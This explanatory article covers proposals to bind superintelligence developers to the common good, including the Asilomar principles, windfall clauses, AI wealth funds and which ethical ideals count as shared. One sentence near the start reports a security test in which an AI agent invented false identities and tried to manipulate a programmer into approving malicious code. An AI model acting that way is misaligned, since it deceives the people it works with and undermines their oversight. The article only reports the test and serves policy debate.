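# International cooperation on superintelligence: proposals to bind developers to the common good and to safety

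## Superintelligence, its developers and the kinds of promise they can make

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Nobody has built it. Since the 2010s, philosophers, AI researchers, AI companies and some governments have proposed that anyone who tries to build it should first accept an obligation to use it for everyone's benefit, make it serve ideals that most people share, and take due care over safety and the distant future. The proposals range from one-sentence statements of principle to treaties with inspectors.

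The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* applies it to any intellect, whatever hardware or tissue it runs on, and counts scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields such an intellect must cover. The chess computer Deep Blue does not meet the definition because it was good only at chess. The scientific community does not meet it either, because although it achieves things that no single person can, it is too loosely connected to count as one mind, and nobody can hold a conversation with it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including research, so that early versions might quickly build better ones, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

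A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Training uses compute, meaning processing power, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Frontier training needs so much compute that few organisations can compete, which is one reason binding the developers looks feasible. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An aligned superintelligence could still serve only one company or government, if its developers intend that.

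As of December 2026, no developer has announced a superintelligence, but models work as agents that take long series of actions on computers with little supervision, and they contribute to the research behind their successors. The developers most likely to build a superintelligence are the American frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed by Chinese developers. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described laboratories and investors organising around the possibility that AI will soon improve itself. It also described a security test in which an Anthropic agent invented false identities and tried to manipulate a real programmer into approving malicious code. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) reported that a new entrant, Recursive Superintelligence, raised $650 million with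 fewer than 30 employees and no product, which suggests that investors don't think they already know which developer will win.

### The common good principle

Bostrom called the central promise the common good principle and gave it its standard wording in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*: "Superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all of humanity and in ..." According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom thought a formal worldwide project would be hard to start while few people took the prospect seriously, and offered a moral norm as a form of collaboration that suited the time. In the earlier paper, Bostrom had already argued that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of what a superintelligence could provide, but the 2014 wording leaves out the other creatures.

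The principle reached the wider community of AI researchers through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which held a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers distilled a list of principles from existing reports and revised it after surveying the participants. Small groups then reworked the list at the meeting, and a final survey measured support for each version. At least 90 per cent of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

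Principle 23, the last of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), is a slightly altered version of Bostrom's common good principle: "Superintelligence should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals ..." The words "rather than one state or organization" are new, and they matter because they rule out the two most obvious ways of breaking the promise.

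The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists among the signatories Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the late Stephen Hawking, along with more than 3,800 other researchers and experts. Some of these people have had the power to keep or break the promise. The same article reports that California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018 without a dissenting vote. In 2023 the state's Assembly took up a second resolution and passed it by 74 votes to none. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes this resolution as virtually identical to the first. CalMatters' record (2023) ends with its referral to a Senate committee.

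Votes like these show that the principle is easy to accept, partly because it is vague. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who attended the conference, said in *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017) that the drafters had to be general enough for agreement and specific enough not to be empty. Principle 23 leans towards the general, leaving open what counts as a benefit, whose ideals qualify and who would judge. Bostrom accepted a vague formula as a start and expected others to make it into requirements that could be checked later.

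### Benefit, ideals and safety

The common good principle contains a promise of benefit for all and a promise to serve shared ideals. It is silent on safety, which the Asilomar list covers elsewhere. The list as a whole gives each promise somewhat more content:

- **Benefit for all.** Principles 14 and 15 ask that AI empower as many people as possible and that its economic gains reach all of humanity.
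- **Shared ideals.** Principles 10 and 11 ask that AI systems act in line with human values, and name dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity.
- **Safety and long-term effects.** Principle 5 asks developers to cooperate so that none cuts corners. Principle 21 asks for precautions in proportion to the expected harm, and principle 22 for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves.

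A developer can keep one of these promises and break another, and Bostrom describes a separate disaster for each. The creators might build a superintelligence that serves only themselves. A well-meaning team might make a mistake in specifying the machine's goal, so that it converts the Earth into paperclip factories. Or the machine might create a world that people think they want but that has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. A company's pledge to give all its profits to the poor would do nothing to prevent the second disaster.

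### From public statement to inspected treaty

Whether anyone should rely on such promises depends a good deal on their form. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, because they would notice if it were broken and whoever made it would lose something by breaking it.

A public statement is the weakest form of promise. Signing the Asilomar principles required almost nothing of the signatories, and nobody checks their conduct against the text. The institute behind the principles acknowledged in its 2018 article that they "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Much international agreement on AI is likewise soft law, meaning declarations and pledges between states or companies that carry no legal penalty. Even California's resolutions, which came from a legislature, only expressed support for guiding values and did not require anyone to act.

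A company charter commits an organisation, whereas an open letter may commit only the people who sign it. Employees and journalists can compare the company's conduct with the text, as they have with OpenAI's 2018 Charter, but the company can usually rewrite the text.

A contract gives someone else the right to take the developer to court. The best-known proposal of this kind is the windfall clause, in which a company promises in advance to give away a share of any profits above a very high level. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes it as a way to distribute the benefits of AI. Bostrom had suggested a trillion dollars a year as a possible threshold. Few firms expect ever to earn that much, so signing the clause has a low expected cost, but enforcing it might be harder. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a study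 of bargains struck before advanced AI arrives, notes that courts in most common-law countries generally do not let people sign away income from a contract that does not yet exist. That doctrine concerns private bargains and may not apply to a well-drafted corporate clause, but it is a reason not to assume that courts will enforce every promise about future wealth.

National law binds every developer in the country, including those that made no promises, and the state can fine or close a company that disobeys. But the law applies only within the country's borders, and a later legislature can repeal it.

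Only a treaty can bind rival states to each other, and inspection lets each see whether the other complies. Forethought gives the example of SALT and START, which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear arsenals and relied on satellites and on-site visits to check compliance. Punishing a breach is harder, since no authority stands above the great powers. Sanctions and a damaged reputation would mean little to a state that expected its breach to win it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could take most future resources for itself. The ranking is therefore rough, and a treaty without inspectors may restrain developers less than a national statute with a competent regulator.

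### The argument for promising early

Bostrom wanted people to adopt the principle before anyone knew who stood to gain by breaking it. Bostrom and colleagues develop the point with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people choose fair rules for a society when they do not know what place they will have in it. Rawls meant this as a thought experiment, but with superintelligence some of the ignorance is real, because nobody is sure when or where it will arrive or who will build it. Most people also benefit less from each extra unit of wealth the more they have, so they should prefer a certain share to a gamble on everything or nothing, and an early agreement to share would insure them against ending up with nothing.

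Forethought illustrates this with numbers. Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of winning a contest that will leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Suppose also that each side values resources by their logarithm, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal to split the total evenly would give each side about 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

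The gain shrinks as a leader emerges, and there is almost nothing left to bargain over when the leader is nearly certain to win. On these assumptions, a side that wins with probability *p* values its gamble at 10,000^*p* units and will accept no smaller share. This is about 4,000 units at a 90 per cent chance of winning and about 9,100 at 99 per cent. The leader will reject an even split once its chance of winning exceeds roughly 92 per cent.

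The result depends heavily on using a logarithm to value the units. A government that valued the last unit as highly as the first would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units and so would turn down the 5,000.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* reports a similar result in a model of competing companies. When no firm clearly leads, the model often yields a windfall clause that raises both safety and every firm's expected payoff. The firms gain most from the clause when their competition is most dangerous.

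Greene gives a different reason for acting early, which doesn't depend on a bargain. In the interview with Conn, Greene said the exercise was valuable because it spread an expectation "before anyone has a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it". Such a norm might make a later seizure of the benefits look like theft, even to the people who work for the winner. It is hard to say how much that would matter when the winner has so much to gain.

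Neither argument shows that an early promise will hold. The side that discovers it is winning has the most to gain by breaking it, so the parties would need to set up inspections and penalties while both still want them. They would also be deciding without knowing many things besides who will win. Forethought treats unwise early decisions as the main objection to such deals, and points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. But whoever is ahead by the review date will demand better terms.

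Bostrom's two conditions are also hard to meet at the same time. People bargain most easily while no one knows who will win, but few will bother until superintelligence looks like a real prospect. In 2014 it looked remote to most governments. By late 2026 the prospect is real enough to move hundreds of millions of dollars, and the field of likely winners has narrowed, though not yet to one.

### Doubts that the idea is ripe for rules

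Some critics think superintelligence is too remote to govern. One of them, the computer scientist Cal Newport, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build it, that larger language models will not be nearly enough, and that talk of self-improving AI recycles an idea from the 1960s. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has called predictions of smarter-than-human machines by 2030 baseless, because nobody can state what operations a machine would carry out to build them. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), Häggström replies that this argument proves too much. That seems right, because by the same standard nobody could have foreseen any invention before making it. Developers also train today's models without writing out their operations, which the training process finds.

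Doubt about timing is easier to defend. Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the usual forecasts combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go, and a reader may accept the first and question the second. Slow progress would weaken the case for burdensome measures such as foreign inspection, but not for cheap ones such as a windfall clause, which costs a company nothing if the windfall never comes. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the Asilomar principles, but the institute's account of the conference quotes him complaining that talk of imminent superhuman AI distracted from job losses and terrorism.

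Others object that the notion is too vague. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* interprets their view as being that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and disagrees. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues more narrowly that excellent results on one kind of task do not show broad ability, and that strange errors do not disprove it. If so, no single test could establish that a system outperforms people in practically every field. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, made a related objection to Bostrom's chapter, saying that "AI"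 is too coarse a category and that the cooperation needed depends on what exactly developers are building. A statement of principle can leave the term vague, but a court or an inspector needs something to measure, such as the compute used in training or performance on named tasks, and the choice of measure will decide which developers the promise binds.

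## What benefit for all of humanity would require

People who want superintelligence to benefit all of humanity often say that it should serve the public good, meaning everyone's interest. Economists use the term "a public good" more narrowly, for something that is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop people from using it. The textbook example is the light from a lighthouse, since one ship's use doesn't dim it for the next and the keeper can't hide it from captains who haven't paid.

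Superintelligence would probably not be a public good in the economists' sense, but it could still serve everyone's interest. Access to an AI model is excludable, because the company selling it can close any customer's account, and rival, because processors busy with one customer's request can't handle another's. Tap water is also excludable and rival, yet many cities supply it to every household because they chose to pay for the pipes. A developer could likewise restrict access to its model, charge for it, and still arrange for the gains to reach everyone.

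The promise is therefore about who has a claim to the gains. *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) quotes Greene as saying of advanced AI, which no one yet has, that "this is not a private good". John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, told Conn that the Asilomar wording should add that people must benefit regardless of their wealth or their country's GDP.

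Unlike the gains from superintelligence, the danger has both features of what economists call a public good. Nobody could opt out of a global catastrophe, and one person's exposure would not reduce anyone else's. The gains, however, reach only the people whom someone decides to include.

### The argument from shared risk

Bostrom and colleagues build their main argument for sharing on this difference. They call the danger a risk externality, which means a danger that a developer's work imposes on people who neither took part nor consented. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. The argument runs as follows:

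1. Building superintelligence carries some risk of catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.
2. Everyone alive at the time bears that risk, including people who had no part in the project and never agreed to it.
3. Fairness requires that people who bear the risk of a project also get a commensurate share of the gains if it goes well.
4. So a fair project must give a share to everyone alive at the time, including the girl in Azerbaijan.

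Premise 1 requires only a small risk, and premise 2 follows almost automatically if the catastrophe is extinction. Premise 3 is the most debatable, because people often ignore it in ordinary life. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day without paying them for the risk. But a pedestrian injured by a car can usually claim compensation afterwards, whereas nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers would consider compensating people for a risk of harm when compensation afterwards would be impossible or unlikely. They caution that the principle would discourage many useful experiments if innovators had to pay for the risks they create but got no credit for the benefits.

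Compensation commensurate with the risk would be very large. If, for illustration, the project had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and an average person would want $50,000 to accept a 1 per cent chance of death, the developer would owe 7.6 billion people $380 trillion, more than four times what the world produced in 2017. No company or state could pay that in advance. Only a successful superintelligence could create that much wealth, so the compensation has to be a share of the gains, which people would receive only if the project succeeds.

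Bostrom and colleagues use the term "universal benefit" for the resulting requirement that everyone who faces the risk gets some share. It applies to each person, so it is stricter than the Asilomar aim of benefiting "as many people as possible". The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that Asilomar-style reasoning could justify severely harming a small group if that made the wider community happier overall. Universal benefit would at least require that the small group get something.

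### A method for people who disagree about equality

An argument from fairness persuades only people who care about fairness, and people disagree about how much economic equality a government should pursue. Bostrom and colleagues try to avoid this problem with what they call a vector field approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political outlooks, and each arrow shows which way the prospect of superintelligence should shift the views of someone with that outlook.

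The method is to find a rule for converting the weight a person now gives to economic equality into the weight that person should give it in the special circumstances superintelligence would bring. The simplest rule adds the same amount for everyone. A socialist and a libertarian would still disagree, but both would have moved in the same direction, and a policy that goes that way could win support from each.

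The method works only if superintelligence shifts different outlooks in a similar way. If each ideology reacted differently, *f* would be just a lookup table, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. They also say the risk argument applies only to people who give fairness some weight. For everyone else, they offer an argument from abundance and an insurance argument, that people who don't know who will win should agree to share.

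### Why giving something may matter more than giving a lot

The argument from abundance starts from a guaranteed income of $40,000 per person per year. Paying this to the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would cost $304 trillion a year. For that to be only 5 per cent of world output, output would have to be about $6 quadrillion a year.

World output in 2017 was about $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for differences in prices between countries. It would have to grow 75-fold on the first measure and nearly 50-fold on the second, which is about six doublings in either case. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, has argued that once machines match human intelligence, output could double every year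 or even every month.

In 2017, the same 5 per cent of output would have paid each person about $530, and an income of $40,000 for everyone would have cost nearly four times world output. Growth on this scale would therefore make such a policy easily affordable, even if people were no more generous than they are now.

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in an extremely rich world, the most important thing is that the powerful give at least something. They call this epsilon-magnanimity, after the letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive quantity. Whether a poor state spends 0.1 per cent of its output on foreign aid or nothing hardly matters, because 0.1 per cent would change little. But if an extremely rich state could give the whole world an excellent standard of living for 0.1 per cent of its output, the choice between 0.1 per cent and nothing would matter enormously,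 while the choice between 1 per cent and 10 per cent might matter little.

They apply the same reasoning to values other than income. A planner who cares mostly about consumers and only slightly about animals will allow factory farming while other ways of producing meat are expensive. That planner will discourage it once the country is rich enough, whereas a planner who doesn't care about animals at all never will.

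A very small gift would make everyone well off only after a great deal of growth. With world output at $6 quadrillion, a gift of 5 per cent pays everyone $40,000 a year and a gift of 0.1 per cent pays everyone $800, an enormous difference to someone who has lost their job to machines. For 0.1 per cent to pay $40,000, output would have to double eleven or twelve times from its 2017 level. Until then, the size of the gift matters a great deal, so a useful promise would name a percentage or a minimum standard of living. Epsilon-magnanimity also can't help with things that stay scarce, such as political office or a house on a particular street.

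### The windfall clause

A windfall clause would put such a percentage into a contract. In Bostrom's 2014 version, everything a firm earned above a ceiling of perhaps $1 trillion a year would go to humanity, either in equal shares or by some other universal moral standard. Investors could still get very rich, but a firm at the ceiling would have no financial reason to earn more. A fixed ceiling would also shrink relative to a growing economy.

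O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) replaced the ceiling with brackets, like those of an income tax, and tied them to gross world product, the total output of the world economy. They offered the rates only as an illustration. In their example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of that slice the firm gives away | Size of the slice in the example | Amount the firm owes |
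|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1 to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1 to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| 10 to 100% | 50% | none | $0 |

The firm owes $488.12 billion, a little under 10 per cent of its profits. Bostrom's version would have taken $4 trillion, ignoring inflation. Divided equally among 7.6 billion people, the smaller sum would give each about $64 a year. One firm's windfall clause would fall far short of a basic income for the world, although $488 billion could do a lot of good if it went to the people who needed it most.

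The 1 per cent bracket exists mainly for legal and practical reasons. A firm that has already made small payments will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound, and the distributors get some practice while the sums are small. In 2018, only Saudi Aramco's profits reached this bracket. Apple's were about 0.06 per cent of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that signing would have an expected cost of $649 million in present value. They assumed that a firm had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the profits in the example by 2060 and would then owe the same amount every year forever. They discounted future payments at 10 per cent a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms. For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave about $414 million. The usual discounting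 formula gives an expected cost closer to $1.1 billion, which is still small for a large technology company.

The low expected cost also supports their argument that American law permits the clause. Company directors in Delaware, where many large American firms are incorporated, must act in the company's interest, but courts there give them considerable freedom over charitable gifts. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors had valued the company at $100 million, and the options later earned him more than $5.3 billion.

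Both points weaken as the windfall gets closer. If a leading developer now has a 10 per cent chance of earning the same profits starting in ten years, the expected cost of signing is roughly $200 billion. Directors would find a gift of that size far harder to justify to shareholders or to a Delaware court. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive.

Companies may still offer money when they fear something worse. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

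### Public wealth funds and AI dividends

Valenti writes in *The Intelligence Dividend* that the windfall clause has "mostly sat on the shelf". Valenti's proposal would begin with a small fee on the electricity that large AI data centres use. In 2026 the debate moved towards public ownership of shares in AI companies.

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April, in a paper that also covered the electricity grid and the social safety net, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* explains that the fund would give every citizen a stake, including those who own no shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company had received more than 400 responses by June.

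In the same month, President Trump spoke in favour of making the public partners in the AI companies and called the idea "a beautiful thing", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this existed, although the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM.

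A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public a half stake in the largest American AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, put the fund's value at about $7 trillion. An initial dividend of 5 per cent would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each person in the United States. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the fund would also pay for housing and other public needs.

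OpenAI has reportedly discussed a much smaller transfer, a 5 per cent stake for the US government (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth $42.5 billion. If it also paid out 5 per cent a year, each American would get about $6 a year.

Other politicians have taken up the idea. Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, proposed an AI dividend as insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The British MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

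Prospect traces public funds of this kind to a school fund in nineteenth-century Texas and describes Norway's fund, which has invested the country's petroleum revenue since 1990 and now manages over $2 trillion. With shares, the public gains as soon as the companies grow, whereas under the windfall clause it has to wait until one of them earns 1 per cent of world output. But a government that owns part of a company also profits when it regulates that company lightly. Schena (2026) warned in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that a fund owning AI stock for all Americans would involve many hard choices.

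On the argument from risk, the larger problem is that these schemes are national. The girl in Azerbaijan would get nothing from an American or a British fund, though she bears the same risk as an American or British child. The windfall clause compares best with taxation on this point, because a private contract can send money across borders without waiting for any legislature, though O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be preferable overall.

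A few proposals aim to benefit the whole world. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a plan for a social safety net open to everyone on Earth. Yelizarova, one of the Windfall Trust's founding researchers, argues for a global dividend in *The Missing Institution*. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* mentions an "AI Growth Bond", which would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The Windfall Trust worked with the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* team on a public dialogue about how to share AI wealth. No global scheme has the backing that Trump and Sanders have given to a national fund, probably because most of the people it would help can't vote in American elections.

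### A company that shares the money and keeps the power

A company that paid every adult in the world a generous income would keep its promise to benefit humanity, measured by income, even if it kept sole control of the superintelligence that earned the money. Bostrom and colleagues give a reason to spread power widely too. Most people would rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than take a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of none. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want everyone to keep some guaranteed power, or a set of rights that nobody can take away.

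The income would also be insecure. Automated police and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or of other elites, and a company with the same tools could stop the payments whenever it liked. If people can't make the company resume paying, the income is only a favour, which is poor compensation for a risk they had no choice about.

The windfall clause does not address who should control advanced AI, a question O'Keefe and colleagues explicitly set aside. Even if a firm paid in shares, they would want those shares to carry no votes. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats profit-sharing as only one of several things people mean by democratising AI. The Sanders bill does include some control, since a commission could block company decisions that would hurt Americans. That would help against an overbearing company, but it would leave the decisions with one country.

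### A state that shares only with its allies

A state might share the gains from superintelligence generously with friendly countries and give its rivals nothing. It could call this international cooperation, and this would be better than keeping everything. But it would still fail the test of universal benefit, because people in the excluded countries faced the same danger.

A state can reasonably object that sharing advanced AI could strengthen an enemy's army. The risk depends on what it shares. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes between sharing resources such as computing power, widening access to AI systems, and sharing some of the financial proceeds. It warns that some of these options could raise security concerns. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* combines the redistribution of gains with a rule against spreading dangerous capabilities. A state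 could withhold its models and chips from a rival country and still pay for medicines and incomes there. A hostile government might seize some of the money, so the state should choose the form of payment carefully, but this doesn't justify giving the country's people nothing.

Self-interest can also distort how benefits are shared. *Options and Motivations* notes that the US government might support benefit sharing to further its own economic and security interests. A government with this motive will send the most to countries whose support it needs, which may not be the poorest or the most exposed, and it has no reason to continue once it no longer needs them.

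### Would sharing weaken the incentive to build?

A firm that must give away part of its largest possible profits may invest less in pursuing them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that such profits are unlikely and so make up little of a firm's present value. In the 20 per cent bracket, a firm also keeps 80 cents of every extra dollar of profit before tax. They add that more innovation isn't always better when the public bears much of the danger. The point about unlikely profits holds when a firm signs, but if the firm were close to the threshold, the cost would affect its every investment decision.

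Investors could also prefer a rival that hasn't signed, which could let the company that shares less with the public win. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could issue new preferred shares whose holders would be paid from the windfall before the public. This might help a signatory raise money, but investors as a whole would still give up whatever goes to the public. If every leading developer had to accept the same terms, investors couldn't avoid those terms by backing another leading developer. That favours a law or a joint agreement over pledges that each firm makes alone.

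### Could anyone enforce the promise against a dominant firm?

The ordinary ways a firm might evade the clause look manageable. It might try to move its profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should cover subsidiaries. It might sell its most valuable AI systems to a company that never signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so the clause would still apply.

A harder problem is that any firm with large obligations under the clause would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It could hire the best lawyers, or bribe and threaten judges and legislators. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the firm pay the other side's legal fees, and giving the distributors part ownership of the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in court. They admit that none of this is sure to work if the rule of law breaks down. Part ownership looks the most promising because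 the public would hold its shares before the firm became dominant, instead of having to collect a debt from it afterwards, though shares are also worth something only while courts can protect them.

Even when courts work well, enforcement poses a more technical difficulty. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* examines what an English court could do about a broken clause, either award damages or order the firm to perform the contract, and notes that other common-law countries have broadly similar rules. A promise to benefit humanity in general is awkward to enforce because someone in particular has to sue. The 2020 design deals with this by making the distributor the other party to the contract.

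### Can money make up for the lack of consent?

Paying people for a risk imposed on them doesn't mean they accepted it. It is wrong to play Russian roulette with a stranger's head, even if the stranger survives and gets a large cheque. Lin made a similar complaint to Conn, that talk of shared benefit comes naturally to engineers, who like to weigh pros and cons, but can leave out rights and duties.

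This objection doesn't defeat the argument from risk if the argument is only that a fair project must share its gains. It doesn't follow that sharing the gains makes a project fair, and Bostrom and colleagues don't say that it does. A developer who cited a windfall clause as permission to take any risk it liked would be misusing the argument.

Requiring everyone's agreement is unworkable because a single refusal would stop the project. Delay also harms people who never agreed to it. Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence might lead to treatments for ageing. If so, some people alive today would die waiting for them. The nearest practical substitute for individual consent is a decision by governments that answer to their people, but many governments don't, and the girl in Azerbaijan is too young to vote in any case.

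Consent could also lose much of its value if AI systems become very persuasive. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that a person's agreement might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or an AI guardian approved the deal. A developer with such a system could get billions of people to accept its terms, so their agreement means more if they give it before the system exists.

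## Which ethical ideals are shared, and what to leave open for later generations

Besides benefit for all, the common good principle requires that superintelligence serve "widely shared ethical ideals". That could mean at least four things:

- ideals that almost everyone already holds
- principles that people with different moral views can each accept for their own reasons
- what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer
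- a bargain that gives every moral view some weight

How a superintelligence draws on human values would change what it does. Most people buy meat from factory farms, so a superintelligence that followed today's majority would probably leave the farms alone. One that followed what people would want if they were better informed might close them. One that followed a bargain between people with different values might keep the farms but ban the cruellest practices, because the people who care about animals often care a great deal.

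### Ideals almost everyone already holds

On the simplest reading, an ideal is widely shared if large majorities in every major culture accept it today. This reading is attractive because anyone can check it by asking people.

There is some evidence of agreement. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), describes a 2019 study of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. In it, Jobin and colleagues found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy.

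The main objection is that people who use the same words for their ideals disagree about what those ideals require. Two governments can both support fairness when one means only that an AI system should treat applicants without bias, and the other means that the gains from AI should go to the poor. Jobin and colleagues found deep differences of this kind among the guidelines they studied. Companies had written the largest share of these guidelines, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. The study is therefore better evidence of what institutions in rich countries publish than of what people worldwide believe.

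Developers could ask the public directly which ethical ideals they share. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme has supported research on this, including *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). But a developer that consults the public still chooses whom to ask, what to ask and whether to act on the answers.

A defender of the simple reading can reply that some agreement is specific enough to use, and can point to human rights law.

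### Human rights treaties as evidence

Treaties are better evidence of shared ideals than ethics guidelines because a government that ratifies a treaty accepts legal obligations. Bostrom and colleagues cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and two covenants of 1966 that made its ideals legally binding. Nearly every country has ratified both covenants, but the United States and China have each ratified only one.

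| Covenant | Examples of what it protects | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and Political Rights | free speech, fair trials, voting | ratified in 1992, with reservations | signed in 1998, not ratified |
| Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | food, housing, health care, education | signed in 1977, not ratified | ratified |

*UN Treaty Bodies and China*, from the organization Human Rights in China, covers China's record. In March 2026, the advocacy site Unratified counted 173 parties to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The United States was still not a party.

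These gaps matter because China and the United States are the countries most likely to build a superintelligence. China has not accepted a legal duty to protect the political freedoms that would let people object to how a superintelligence treats them, and the United States has not accepted the treaty that comes closest to promising benefits for all. Gabriel describes a similar trade-off in general terms. Rights against harm have wide support but give a designer little guidance about what to aim for, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support.

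The firmest agreement is on a few prohibitions. International lawyers use the term *jus cogens* for rules that no state may set aside, and they generally agree that these include the bans on slavery, torture and genocide. States do break these rules, but hardly any defends a right to do so. A developer could treat these bans as fixed limits, which would exclude some of the worst uses of superintelligence but leave nearly everything else undecided.

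Human rights mainly protect people against their own governments, so someone would have to work out what those rights require of a machine. Gabriel cites the philosopher Henry Shue's view that rights guard against the standard threats of their time. If AI creates new threats, people may need rights that no existing treaty contains.

### An overlapping consensus

John Rawls thought that people could live under common principles without agreeing on a religion or a moral theory. In what he called an overlapping consensus, people endorse the same principles for a limited subject, each for their own reasons. One person may support human rights because they believe life is sacred, another because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and a third because they think rights reduce suffering.

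Gabriel applies the idea to AI by seeking principles that people who disagree can all regard as fair. He rejects trying to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Every leading theory has implications that most people find unacceptable. Even someone who found the right theory could not expect to convince everyone else by argument, so building it into a powerful machine would mean imposing it on them.

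On this reading, a consensus requires more than agreement in a poll. People must continue to endorse the principles after seeing them in practice, and the principles must give concrete guidance. Gabriel thinks it may be premature to claim that a consensus on AI exists by these standards.

One proposal is that people who don't already share ethical ideals could still reach agreement through discussion and voting. The researcher Mahendra Prasad has suggested that an AI system's most basic rules, its "constitution", should need stronger public endorsement than its everyday ones. Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe and would forbid actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want humans to keep some control and would give priority to the worst-off.

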